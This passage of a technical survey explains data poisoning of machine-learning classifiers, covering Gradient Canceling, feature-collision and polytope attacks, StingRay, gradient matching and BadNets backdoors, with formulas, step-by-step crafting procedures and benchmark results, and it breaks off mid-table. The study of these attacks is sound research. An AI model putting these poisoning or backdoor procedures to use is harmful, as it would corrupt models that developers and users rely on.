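Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, approach the limits from the other end. They suppose that the attacker has already picked some bad weights $w$ and work out how many poisons it takes to make training end there. Training can end at $w$ only if the gradients of the clean data and the poisons cancel. For logistic regression with two classes, this requires a budget of at least

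$$\tau = \max\left\{\frac{w \cdot g}{0.278},\; 0\right\}$$

where $g$ is the average gradient of the clean data at $w$. The numerator measures how strongly the clean data push the model away from the bad weights, and 0.278 is the most that one poison can do to hold it there.

This maximum comes from the logistic loss. A poison supports the bad weights only if the bad model gives it the attacker's label. Let $t$ be the bad model's score in favour of that label. The poison's support is then $t/(1+e^t)$, which is the score multiplied by the model's remaining error. A poison with a small score provides little support, and so does one with a very large score, because the model already fits it almost perfectly. Support is greatest at $t = 1.28$, where the model gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.78. The model is therefore expected to learn effective poisons well, even in an attack that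 works by contradiction.

The threshold applies to particular weights and does not directly limit the loss of accuracy. In the one-feature model, any negative weight reverses every prediction, but the cost varies enormously:

| Target weight | Minimum budget | Size of the poisons ($r$) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 262% | 1.3 |
| −0.1 | 19% | 12.8 |
| −0.01 | 1.8% | 128 |

An attacker who only wants to cause errors would choose the last row if the victim accepted such extreme inputs. If the victim doesn't, the attacker needs a larger budget. The threshold and the results on poison size therefore describe the same trade-off between how extreme the inputs are and how large the budget must be.

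For a linear classifier with two classes and no restrictions on the poisons, a budget above $\tau$ is also sufficient. If the poisons are restricted, an attack may still fail above $\tau$. With more classes, one poison can do more to hold the bad weights in place, so the minimum budget is lower, at about a quarter of $\tau$ for ten classes. The same minimum applies to neural networks with ten classes. In both cases, meeting the minimum may not be enough for the attack to succeed. Least-squares regression has no threshold, because a single poison can have an arbitrarily large gradient in any direction.

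### Neural networks

The one early attack on neural networks that Hong and colleagues list, by Muñoz-González and colleagues in 2017, barely lowered their accuracy.

Lu, Kamath and Yu returned to the two-level problem in 2022 with Total Gradient Descent Ascent. This attack alternates between training the victim for a step and updating the poisons, and each update accounts for how the victim's weights would respond to a change in the poisons. Their 2023 attack, Gradient Canceling, avoids the two-level problem. The attacker first damages a trained network by changing its weights directly, then adjusts the poison images until their gradients cancel those of the clean data at the damaged weights. The poisons start as ordinary training images and keep their labels. In both attacks, the victim then trains a new network from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together.

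Lu and colleagues compared the two attacks. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points:

| Data and model | 2022 attack, 3% budget | 2022 attack, 100% budget | Gradient Canceling, 3% budget | Gradient Canceling, 100% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 2.8 | 9.0 | 23.0 | 67.0 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 1.1 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.5 | 17.2 | 13.7 | 18.3 |
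| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 4.4 | 14.3 | 13.2 | 20.2 |

So the weak results before 2023 were partly due to weak attacks. But networks were still more robust than the linear model on the same digits, perhaps because they have enough capacity to fit many of the poisons separately.

The threshold gives less protection here than you would expect from its formula, because an attacker can do most of the harm without reaching the target weights. For the four targets in the table, the minimum budget, adjusted for the number of classes, was between roughly 10% and 30%, so a budget of 3% could not produce the damaged weights. Yet on CIFAR-10 a 3% budget lowered accuracy by 13.7 points, nearly two thirds of the 21.7-point drop that the damaged weights would have caused.

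The size of the poisons' values also matters for networks. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poisons to the range of values in the clean training set, the loss at a 3% budget fell from 9.6 to 5.9 points for the convolutional network and from about 23 to 11 for logistic regression.

In 2024, Lu, Yang and colleagues found an even wider gap for networks whose early layers stay fixed while the victim trains only a linear classifier on top. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, they used Gradient Canceling with a budget of 3%. Accuracy fell by 29.5 points when the victim trained the classifier on the same dataset as the pretrained layers, and by 39.4 points when the dataset was different. The poisons had far larger pixel values than real images and were unrecognisable. When a penalty kept them close to the clean images they started from, accuracy fell by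 only 2.5 and 4.4 points.

The penalty that made the poisons look like clean images also made their labels roughly correct, because the poisons kept their original labels. Correctly labelled images conflict little with the clean data, so some of the lost damage may be due to the labels rather than the realism. The result therefore doesn't establish that realistic poisons do little general damage. Lu, Yang and colleagues recovered part of the lost damage by first searching for harmful points in feature space and then for ordinary-looking images that the fixed layers would map close to those points.

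## Targeted attacks on a frozen feature extractor

An attacker who wants one photograph of a coat classified as a dress only has to change the model's prediction at one point in feature space. This is easiest in transfer learning, where the victim reuses a network trained for another task. In the simplest version, the victim keeps the network's layers frozen as a feature extractor and trains only a new last layer, usually on a much smaller dataset.

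Training a classifier on a frozen feature extractor doesn't change the positions of images in feature space, so an attacker with a copy of the network can calculate those positions before the victim starts training.

### Why the damage can stay local

Take a classifier of dogs and fish. Let $f(x)$ be an image's list of features and $w$ the weights of the last layer, with a positive score $w \cdot f(x)$ meaning "fish". The target image $t$ is a fish, and the training set includes a poison with the same features as $t$ and the label "dog". The target's features split into two parts,

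$$f(t) = u + r$$

where $u$ is a weighted sum of the features of clean training images and $r$ is the remainder, at right angles to all of them. If $r$ is not zero, the model can fit the poison by subtracting a multiple $c\,r$ from its weights. The clean training images keep their scores, because $r \cdot f(x) = 0$ for each of them. The scores of the poison and the target both fall by $c\,\|r\|^2$, and a large enough $c$ turns both into dogs.

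Such a remainder nearly always exists when there are more features than training images. When there are fewer features, it usually doesn't, and the model can fit the poison only by changing the scores of clean images too. The attacker then has to outweigh the clean fish images that resemble the target. Hong and colleagues call this a local collision.

When there is a remainder, the attack is closer to insertion. The one-poison backdoor of Peinemann and colleagues also uses a direction that clean data don't use. Here $r$ acts as a trigger that the target already has, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the target.

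### Feature-space matching

An attacker who controls the labels could add the target image itself, labelled "dog". Feature-space matching, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, is for attackers who don't control them. It finds the poison $p$ by solving

$$p = \arg\min_x\; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

The first term is the squared distance in feature space between the poison and the target, a fish, so making it small brings the poison's features close to the fish's. The second is the squared distance in pixels between the poison and the base image $b$, a dog, and it keeps the poison looking like a dog. A larger $\beta$ makes the poison look more like the base image but leaves its features farther from the target's.

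The attacker solves the problem in small steps:

1. Start with the base image.
2. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that brings the features closer to the target's.
3. Average the result with the base image, giving the base image a small weight, to pull the picture back towards the dog.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the features are close enough or a set number of rounds is over.

The two terms conflict less than you might expect, because tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a late layer. A model trained on clean data would classify the poison as a fish. When the victim trains on it with the label "dog", the boundary has to rotate until the poison is on the dog side. The target is not in the training set, so training doesn't penalize the model for putting it on the dog side too. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang et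 al., 2019) states that the attack succeeds if the target is closer to the poison than the poison is to the new boundary.

### One poison among 1,800 dogs and fish

Shafahi and colleagues tested the method on InceptionV3, a network that turns each image into 2,048 features. They trained its last layer on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish from ImageNet. They then targeted each of 1,099 test images in a separate run, using a single poison each time. Every run succeeded, and the median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%. Test accuracy, which was 99.5% without poison, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and never by more than 0.4.

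The boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, which gives the new weights a component perpendicular to the old ones that is 39% of the new weights' length. Such a large rotation can reduce accuracy so little only if it lies mostly in directions in which other images hardly differ, as in the calculation with $r$.

Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% success rate is not generally possible. Their classifier had more weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), so it was certain to overfit as long as no two images were identical. The clean images left at least 248 directions in weight space unconstrained.

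The attack also succeeded on all 100 targets tried after the researchers added 900 cats as a third class. They argue that overfitting is still possible because three classes give the model 6,144 weights for 2,700 clean images. That count doesn't strictly guarantee overfitting is possible, since telling any two of the classes apart still depends on 2,048 weights, but the training loss did fall almost to zero.

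*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes an earlier attack on the same task, which estimated how a small change to a training image would affect the loss on the target. Shafahi and colleagues give its success rate as 57%. The comparison is not quite even, because Koh and Liang altered an existing training image so slightly that its 8-bit pixel values stayed the same. Shafahi and colleagues allowed larger changes, although they also reached 100% success when no pixel could change by more than 2 on a scale of 255. Koh and Liang changed 77% of 591 predictions with two altered images per target, and all but one prediction with ten.

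### Surrounding the target

Feature-space matching depends on knowing the victim's network, because a poison that sits beside the target in one network's feature space may be far from it in another's. An attacker who doesn't know the network can match the target in several substitute networks at once and hope that the match carries over. But each substitute adds hundreds or thousands of numbers to match, and Zhu and colleagues found that the optimiser then tends to add visible traces of the target to the poison image. In one of their examples, a fish's tail appears in a picture of a hook.

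Their alternative, the convex polytope attack, uses several poisons that surround the target in feature space without having to be close to it. It minimises the distance between the target and a weighted average of the poisons,

$$\Big\| f(t) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\, f(p_j) \Big\|^2, \qquad c_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j = 1$$

with a limit on how far any pixel may change. The attacker adds up this distance over all the substitute networks, scaled by the length of the target's features, and each network has its own weights $c_j$.

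If the distance is zero, the target is inside the shape that has the poisons as its corners. A linear classifier's score for the target is then the same weighted average of its scores for the poisons. If those scores are all positive, the target's score is too, so any linear classifier that gives every poison the attacker's label must also give it to the target. Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the target is outside the shape, some flat boundary separates it from all the poisons, even if they are its nearest neighbours.

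Surrounding the target should carry over better to an unknown network because the target can end up anywhere in a much larger region. Matching works only if the target ends up within some distance of a single poison, while surrounding works if it ends up within the same distance of any point in the shape the poisons form.

Zhu and colleagues tested feature collision and the convex polytope attack on CIFAR-10. For each of 50 frog images, they used five altered ship images to try to make the model classify the frog as a ship. The victims trained only the last layer, on 500 images, so the poisons were 1% of the data. The attacker had no access to the victims' weights, but had 18 substitute networks trained on the same images as the victims' networks. Feature collision succeeded less than half the time against every victim, while the convex polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more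 against most of them.

*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) describes a weakness in the convex polytope attack. Once the target is just inside the polytope, the loss is zero, so the optimiser does not move it further in. A small difference between networks can then push the target out again. The Bullseye Polytope attack sets all the weights to $1/k$, which puts the target at the centre.

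It also saves time, because finding the weights was the slowest part of the older attack. A full run with five poisons took 47 minutes instead of 1,002. In shorter runs, the success rate averaged over eight victim networks rose from 37% to 43%.

Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine other sets of fixed weights to check that the gain came from centring and not just from fixing the weights. More even weights generally worked better, especially against unfamiliar architectures. In the convex polytope attack, the weights were about as uneven as if only three of the five poisons had contributed.

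Both attacks still depend on the substitute networks and the victim's network having similar training data. When the networks shared no training images, both attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time, and centring hardly helped.

According to Aghakhani and colleagues, the attack mostly failed when the victim's data included clean frogs very close to the target. Often the model also classified a few of the poisons as frogs, so the guarantee for surrounded targets no longer applied. Changing the pixels more did not help beyond a certain point, but adding poisons raised the success rate from 28% with three to 58% with ten. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute this rise to a better chance of outnumbering the clean frogs nearby. Although the attack is targeted, it involves the same majority vote as feature collision, on a small scale.

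### What a common benchmark did to the success rates

These attacks had mostly faced different networks, datasets and limits on the poisons. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, first reproduced a version of the convex polytope experiment in which the attacker knows the victim's network, and got a success rate of 88%. They then changed one thing at a time:

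- Against a network with a different architecture, the rate fell to 16%.
- When the pretraining used random crops and flips of the images and a more common optimiser, it fell below 20%.
- When they mirrored the target image at test time, it fell to 40%.
- When the extractor came from a different dataset than the victim's, as in real transfer learning, it rose to 100%.

The result for mirrored images matters for attacks on physical objects, because an object looks different in each photograph. Aghakhani and colleagues partly solved this problem by centring the poisons on the average features of several photographs of the object. When they used five views of a car, the attack succeeded on about half of the other views, over 16 percentage points more than when they used one.

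Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark with the same conditions for every attack. The extractor is pretrained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, and the victim trains the last layer on 2,500 images from CIFAR-10. Of these, 25 are poisons, in which no pixel may differ from the base image by more than 8 on a scale of 255. The target and the base images are random, and each attack gets 100 trials. The attacker has one network, which is either the victim's or has a different architecture. A second version uses TinyImageNet and 250 poisons. These are the success rates in percent:

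| Attack | CIFAR-10, known network | CIFAR-10, unknown network | TinyImageNet, known network | TinyImageNet, unknown network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-space matching | 22 | 7 | 49 | 2 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 100 | 10.5 |

An appendix to the paper gives lower CIFAR-10 success rates for the first two attacks, 16% and 24% against the known network. By either set of figures, matching succeeds far less often than in the dog and fish experiment, where it succeeded 100% of the time. One reason may be that the overfitting guarantee no longer holds, because the last hidden layer of the benchmark's ResNet-18 has 512 features for 2,500 images. The images are also much smaller, so there are fewer pixels in which to hide a change.

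Success rates against unknown networks are little better than chance. The clean classifiers were wrong on 20–25% of CIFAR-10 test images, so with nine wrong classes, 2–3% of targets would get the attacker's label without any poison. Even knowing the network's architecture doesn't help the attacker much. When Aghakhani and colleagues tried the benchmark's bullseye poisons on another ResNet-18 with different weights, success fell from 85% to 10%.

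The attacker in the benchmark has only one network to work with, though, while the polytope attacks were designed for many. Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested attackers who used several architectures to craft their poisons. These are the success rates against unknown networks on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Poisons | Matching, one network | Matching, several networks | Convex polytope, one network | Convex polytope, several networks |
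|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 19.5 | 8 | 22 |
| 100 | 5 | 33 | 2.5 | 28 |
| 250 | 17 | 69 | 5 | 37 |

The number of networks mattered more here than the choice of attack. With 50 poisons, the convex polytope had no clear advantage over matching, and with 250 it did worse, perhaps because matched poisons all cluster around the target and can outnumber its clean neighbours. So the case for surrounding the target is strongest when the attacker has only a few poisons.

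A budget of 250 is also unrealistic because the dataset has only 250 images per class. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class, no single source supplied more than 14 of the first 100 results.

All these results are for a frozen extractor. If the victim trains every layer, a single matched poison generally fails.

### Changing one prediction with labels alone

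A targeted attacker who can change labels doesn't need to alter any images, only to choose which labels to change. For one attack on handwritten digits in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) sorted the training images by their distance from the target in feature space and flipped the labels one by one until the prediction changed.

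In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest label changes that could make an attack work, meaning that some linear classifier then fits all the training labels and gives the target the attacker's label. Finding this number exactly is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient method for large datasets.

Instead, they calculate an upper bound. They add more copies of the target to the training data than there are training examples, all with the label the attacker wants, and train a classifier on the result. The labels to change are those of the training examples that this classifier gets wrong. In one case, changing two labels among about 1,400 was enough for some linear classifier to classify a 0 as a 4.

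Gupta and colleagues then changed the labels and trained a new classifier to see whether the attack worked. These are some of their averages over all test examples (BERT is a pretrained language model that serves as the feature extractor):

| Dataset | Training examples | Labels changed | Share of labels | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0 against 4 | 1,404 | 11 | 0.8% | 17% |
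| Letters, D against O | 1,335 | 38 | 2.9% | 55% |
| Census records | 80,136 | 2,542 | 3.2% | 33% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullovers against shirts | 10,800 | 1,390 | 12.9% | 98% |
| Tweets, BERT features | 18,000 | 3,795 | 21.1% | 99% |

The low numbers at the top are less alarming than they look, because they mean only that a suitable classifier exists. Ordinary training on the digits and the census records usually found a different one.

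The high numbers probably overstate what an attacker needs. They include every training example that the classifier gets wrong, even if it has nothing to do with the target, and pullovers are hard to tell from shirts. An older method by Yang and colleagues, which uses the victim's model and loss function, needed to change an average of 274 labels (2.5%) on the same Fashion-MNIST data. It found a set of changes for 93% of the test images, but retraining produced the intended label less than half the time.

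The true minimum for Fashion-MNIST is uncertain because the lower bound Gupta and colleagues calculated is close to zero. But even the upper bound of 12.9% is far below the 50% of labels an attacker would have to flip at random to reverse the one-feature model's predictions.

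## Targeted attacks on a fully trained network

When the victim trains every layer, the features of each image change, so the network can learn to separate a poison from the target it was made to match in feature space.

### Why a single poison fails

Shafahi and colleagues tested a single-poison attack on CIFAR-10 with a scaled-down AlexNet, an early image network. They took a network already trained on the clean data, added one poisoned image, and trained all the layers for another 10 epochs. The poison was a frog with pixels altered to match the features of the target, an airplane, so the two images overlapped in feature space before retraining. After retraining, the poison was back among the frogs, the target was still among the airplanes, and the boundary in the last layer had barely changed.

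Their explanation is that the poison exploits flaws in the early layers, which detect simple patterns. Training on the poison with the label "frog" corrects those flaws. This is much like adversarial training, a defence in which the trainer adds manipulated images with correct labels so that the network learns to resist the manipulation.

A short calculation shows why the early layers can do this. When the network takes a training step on the poison $p$, the effect on the target $t$ depends on the inner product of the two images' gradients. In the last layer, this product is proportional to $f(p) \cdot f(t)$, which the attacker has made large. In the first layer of a fully connected network, it is

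$$\big(\delta(p) \cdot \delta(t)\big)\,(p \cdot t)$$

where $\delta(x)$ is the signal that training passes back to that layer for image $x$, and $p \cdot t$ compares the raw pixels. The poison still looks like a frog. Once the average image has been subtracted, its pixels have no more in common with the airplane's than any frog's do. The first layer can therefore change how it responds to the poison with little effect on the target.

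### Fifty poisons with a faint copy of the target

To keep the two images together, Shafahi and colleagues blended the target into each base image before matching the features:

$$b' = \gamma t + (1-\gamma)\,b$$

In their main experiments, the opacity $\gamma$ was at most 0.3, a level that is often hard to notice in such small pictures. They made about 50 poisons this way (0.1% of the 50,000 training images), each from a different base image.

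With 50 poisons at 30% opacity, the attack made the network classify birds as dogs about 60% of the time. The success rate rose with the number of poisons and was lower at 20% opacity. For airplanes and frogs, it was 53% with random targets and 70% with the 50 airplanes that the clean network had classified correctly but with the least confidence.

The attack on one particular airplane failed when Shafahi and colleagues left out the overlay, when they left out the feature matching, and when they made all the poisons from the same frog. A single target is thin evidence, but the pixel term $p \cdot t$ suggests why the overlay and the variety of frogs both matter. Suppose that the target and the base images are unrelated and equally long as lists of centred pixel values. An overlay of 30% then raises the cosine between poison and target from 0 to

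$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3^2+0.7^2}} = 0.39$$

If the 50 base images are also unrelated to each other, they largely cancel out in the sum of the poisons while the target's contributions add up, so the sum has a cosine of 0.95 with the target. If one base image is repeated 50 times, nothing cancels and the cosine stays at 0.39.

The successful attack changed the earlier layers of the network, which moved the target across the decision boundary along with the poisons. The boundary itself rotated by only fractions of a degree, compared with 23 degrees when the feature extractor was frozen.

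These results depend heavily on the training procedure. When Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the setup with 50 poisons and random pairs of classes, the attack succeeded 92% of the time. With a more common optimiser and randomly cropped and flipped training images, the success rate fell to 51%. Mirroring the target at test time reduced it to 7%. Some of the poisons were also unconvincing, and one made from a cat was unrecognisable.

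In all of these experiments, the victim started from a network that had already learned the clean data, so the attacker knew the feature space when the poisoned training began. The attacker has no such known starting point when the victim trains a network from scratch. On the from-scratch version of the CIFAR-10 benchmark, which allows 500 poisons but limits pixel changes to 8 out of 255, feature-space matching succeeded only 1.33% of the time.

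### Does the overlay collide or insert?

The overlay resembles the collision experiment in which Hong and colleagues blended coats into dresses, except that all 50 poisons here contain the same airplane. Hong and colleagues chose their coats at random, so their poisons shared roughly what all coats share, and the clean coats contradicted it. The airplane's wings and the sky behind it also appear in clean airplane images, so linking them to "frog" is a collision. But no clean image contains the airplane's exact outline in the same position, so the network can link that outline to "frog" without contradicting anything, as it did with the white square.

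On the second interpretation, the overlay is a trigger that the target already contains. Shafahi and colleagues mention an earlier backdoor attack that used the same kind of overlay but also had to add it to the test images.

The higher success rate on outlying airplanes fits both readings, since an unusual airplane has fewer clean neighbours to outweigh the poisons and also more features of its own. A better test would be to blend the target faintly into images of cars or cats and see whether the poisoned network classifies them as frogs. If it did, it would have learned the overlay as a trigger. Without such a test, it seems safest to classify the attack as both, as Hong and colleagues do.

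### StingRay

Another attack from 2018 makes up for weak poisons by putting many of them in each training batch. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, call it StingRay and designed it for several kinds of model. The attacker does the following:

1. Pick a training example that is close to the target and already has the label the attacker wants.
2. Change some of its features to resemble the target's.
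3. Discard the result if it noticeably harms a test model.
4. Repeat until the test model misclassifies the target or the budget runs out.

The copying is easiest to see in their attack on a detector of malicious Android apps, where each feature is a readable item such as a permission. Each poison was a harmless app into which the attacker had copied ten features of a malicious app. The detector, a linear model, then classified the malicious app as harmless in half of the attempts, with 77 poisons on average. If the copied features are common in malware, the poisons contradict the clean data and work by collision. If the features are rare, the detector learns something new about them, which is insertion.

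For images, StingRay alters the base image so that its activations in the network's third hidden layer resemble the target's. Suciu and colleagues took a network already trained on CIFAR-10 and updated all its layers on batches of 32 images. They tried 4, 16 and 32 poisons per batch (12.5%, 50% and 100%) and used the number that worked best. The attack succeeded for 70% of 100 targets, with 16 poisons on average. The attacker always aimed for the class that the network ranked second most likely, which is easier than aiming for a random class.

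Even at 12.5%, the four poisons in a batch outnumber the images from the target's class, since the other 28 images would include about three of those. As one would expect from a collision, the network also misclassified test images similar to the target, which lowered its accuracy to 97% of its previous value.

Hiding the network's architecture didn't help much. The attack still succeeded 65% of the time when the attacker crafted the poisons on a shallower network, and 67% of the time on a narrower one. It is harder to get enough poisons into a batch. An attacker might manage this if the victim updates a model on small amounts of new data, but in ordinary training the batches are random. Shafahi and colleagues make the same objection and note that their own attack needs to poison less than 0.1% of the training data.

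### Gradient matching

The overlay and StingRay both rely on a guess about what a poison should share with its target. An attacker can avoid guessing by working on the two-level problem directly, with the target's label as the goal. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) solved it approximately by simulating a few training steps and adjusting the poisons according to the result. It was the first attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but crafting the poisons took 24 networks and as much computation as 8,893 epochs of ordinary training.

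Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a much cheaper approximation. An attacker who could put the target in the training set with the false label would succeed easily, because training would lower the loss on that pair directly. A clean-label attacker can't do this, but can craft poisons that have the same effect on the weights. The attacker minimises

$$1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}, \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(t, y_{\text{adv}}), \qquad g_p = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_i+\Delta_i,\, y_{\text{adv}})$$

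Here $y_{\text{adv}}$ is the false label, the $x_i$ are clean images that belong to that class, and the $\Delta_i$ are small changes to their pixels. The fraction is the cosine between the gradient of the mislabelled target and the combined gradient of the poisons, over the weights of all layers. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction of the gradients because their length varies too much during training.

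The attacker needs one network trained on clean data, and its weights stay fixed throughout:

1. Choose $P$ training images from the class $y_{\text{adv}}$ and change their pixels at random within the limit.
2. Shift, crop or flip the images at random, as the victim might.
3. Calculate the two gradients and adjust the pixels to bring them into line, staying within the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 250 rounds.
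5. Start again from new random changes, eight times in all, and keep the set of poisons with the best match.

If the gradient of the whole training loss has a positive cosine with $g_t$, a small enough training step also lowers the loss on the target's false label. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the two gradients stay aligned in nearly every step, training approaches a point where the gradient of the target's loss is zero. The attacker can't guarantee this alignment, because the poisons are optimised for only one set of weights, but in practice it seems to carry over to the other weights reached during training. When a ResNet-18 was trained from scratch on poisoned data, the average cosine stayed positive throughout, while with clean data it became negative after the first phase of training.

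Geiping and colleagues compared the attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1%, using ten random targets and eight newly trained networks for each. These are the success rates in percent:

| Network | Gradient matching | Bullseye polytope | Feature-space matching | MetaPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network | 86 | 79 | 53 | 35 |
| ResNet-18 | 90 | 4 | 1 | 43 |

The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 255 for ResNet-18. The limit was 32 for the shallower network, except for MetaPoison, which did better with 16. The older methods worked in the shallower network but almost never in ResNet-18, perhaps because a deep network has more layers in which to separate the poison from the target.

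Step 2 of the procedure raised the attack's success rate from 32.5% to 91% against victims who altered their training images. Against victims who didn't, the attack succeeded every time even without step 2.

On the stricter from-scratch benchmark, where the pixel limit is 8, poisons crafted on a ResNet-18 worked 45% of the time against another ResNet-18, 36% against MobileNetV2 and 8% against VGG11. Crafting the poisons on two networks of each type raised the rate against VGG11 to 35%.

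Geiping and colleagues also poisoned ImageNet, which has over a million training images, and trained networks on it from scratch. With a budget of 0.05% and a pixel limit of 8, the attack succeeded against ResNet-18 in eight of ten runs, each with a different target. The poisons all came from one of the 1,000 classes, so the budget of about 640 images covered roughly half of that class.

Crafting the poisons took less than four GPU hours, compared with an estimated 500 GPU days for MetaPoison. The poisons were much less reliable against a commercial service, Google's Cloud AutoML, even with a budget of 0.1% and a pixel limit of 32. For the one target tried, the false label was among the model's top five predictions in all five runs but ranked first in only one.

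### Whether gradient matching is still a collision

Geiping and colleagues plotted gradient-matching poisons in the feature space of a trained victim and found them spread out like clean images of their own class, with no collision with the target. Gradient matching is therefore not feature collision in the narrow sense of matching the target in feature space. The objective applies only to the sum of the poisons' gradients. Each gradient can have a small component in the desired direction while the rest cancels against the others, so no single poison has to resemble the target.

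Hong and colleagues' broader definition fits better. The poisons imitate the target with a false label, which is the simplest collision. Geiping and colleagues point out that the best single poison would be the target itself if there were no limit on the pixel changes. Without the poisons, the cosine is negative for most of training, so the clean data push the other way. The poisons thus contradict the clean data about one image, which is what Hong and colleagues mean by a local collision.

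Feature insertion may still play a part, because the objective specifies how the weights should move but not which features should cause the movement. Some poisons could work by teaching the network a faint pattern that the target happens to contain. Geiping and colleagues also cite Hong and colleagues for the observation that earlier attacks may have aligned gradients as a side effect. If so, gradient alignment may describe these attacks better than feature collision or insertion.

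### Which images are easy to poison

The success rate of an attack can vary widely between targets, even when the average is high. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used gradient matching on the first 100 airplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set. They tried to make networks misclassify each airplane as each of the nine other classes. For each of these 900 attacks, they trained eight networks from scratch with a poisoning budget of 1%. The average success rate was 78.94%. All eight networks gave the false label in 58.67% of the attacks, but at most three did in 17.44%.

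Xu and colleagues looked for ways to predict the difference without running an attack. Their first measure, ergodic prediction accuracy, is the share of correct predictions for an image over the course of clean training:

$$\text{EPA} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_M}{MN}$$

where $M$ is the number of networks, $N$ is the number of epochs for which each one trains, and $c_m$ counts the epochs after which network $m$ labels the image correctly. With 100 networks and 40 epochs, this takes 4,000 predictions per image. If the correct label is unknown, the share of the most frequent prediction serves as a substitute.

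The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 airplanes with the highest scores and 94% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. This agrees with the earlier result for outlying airplanes and would be expected if poisons have to outweigh similar clean images. The network's confidence at the end of training could not replace the score as a predictor of success. In one test, average confidence was above 99.8% for two groups of airplanes, but the attack made the network classify one group as birds 47% of the time and the other 91% of the time.

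Comparing only the extremes makes the score look more predictive than it is. Across 200 randomly chosen airplane images, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. For the bullseye polytope attack, the correlation was −0.51. The low-scoring group may also include images to which the clean network already assigns the attacker's label. In a later comparison, Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of 9,000 pairs of target and false label for this reason.

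Success also depends on which false label the attacker wants. For this, Xu and colleagues define the poisoning distance

$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(t;\, w_c - \eta\, g) = y_{\text{adv}}\}$$

where $f(t;\, w)$ is the label that a network with weights $w$ gives the target, $w_c$ are the clean weights, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the target under the false label at those weights. It is the size of the smallest single step along $-g$ that produces the false label. Gradient matching pushes the weights in this same direction, so a short distance should mean an easy attack. They also take the weights at the end of that step and calculate the minimum budget for reaching them, using the bound of Lu, Kamath and Yu.

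To test the two measures, Xu and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest false labels for each of the ten classes. Each measure ranked the two labels correctly for eight classes, and both ranked them wrongly for horses. Even for the hardest labels, the minimum budget averaged at most 0.34%, well below the attacker's 1%, so it may help to rank attacks but doesn't explain why so many fail.

Adding more poisons doesn't necessarily make a hard attack much more successful. On ten of the hardest CIFAR-10 images, the success rate was 64% with a budget of 1% and only 73% with a budget of 5%, which is equivalent to half the images in a class. On ten of the easiest images, the success rate was 70% with a budget of 0.1%.

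On TinyImageNet, the accuracy score no longer reliably predicted which images were easy to attack. For one pair of classes, gradient matching succeeded 66% of the time on the images with the highest scores, 84% on those in the middle and 25% on those with the lowest. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 training images per class are too few for the network's predictions to settle into a meaningful pattern.

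## Backdoor attacks by feature insertion

Unlike a targeted attacker, a backdoor attacker can alter the test image, and can therefore choose a feature that clean images don't have. The basic attack takes four steps:

1. Choose a trigger, such as a small patch, and a label.
2. Copy some training images, add the trigger to each copy and give it the chosen label.
3. Put the copies into the training set and let the victim train as usual.
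4. After training, add the trigger to any image that the model should get wrong.

This requires no optimisation and no copy of the victim's network, only control over the labels of the poisons.

### Digits and traffic signs

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a single bright pixel as a trigger on MNIST digits. They put it in the bottom right corner after checking that this corner is dark in every clean image. They trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. On images with the bright pixel, the networks failed to output the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. On clean images, their error was at most 0.17 percentage points above the 0.5% of an unpoisoned network.

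In another version, the attacker labeled each triggered digit as the next one up. The network then had to use both the trigger and the digit, because the poisons didn't all share one label. It still gave the attacker's label on more than 99% of triggered images.

The attack worked even when poisons made up only 10% of the training data, though that is a large share by the standards of later work. The attacker in this study also trains the network. In some runs, Gu and colleagues had to change the learning rate or batch size before the network would fit the poisons, so the results don't show what poisoned data alone can do.

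They also attacked a detector of US traffic signs with three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). The poisons were stop signs with a picture the size of a Post-it note added at the bottom and the label "speed limit". These are the accuracies and success rates in percent:

| Trigger | Accuracy, all clean signs | Accuracy, clean speed-limit signs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpoisoned network) | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
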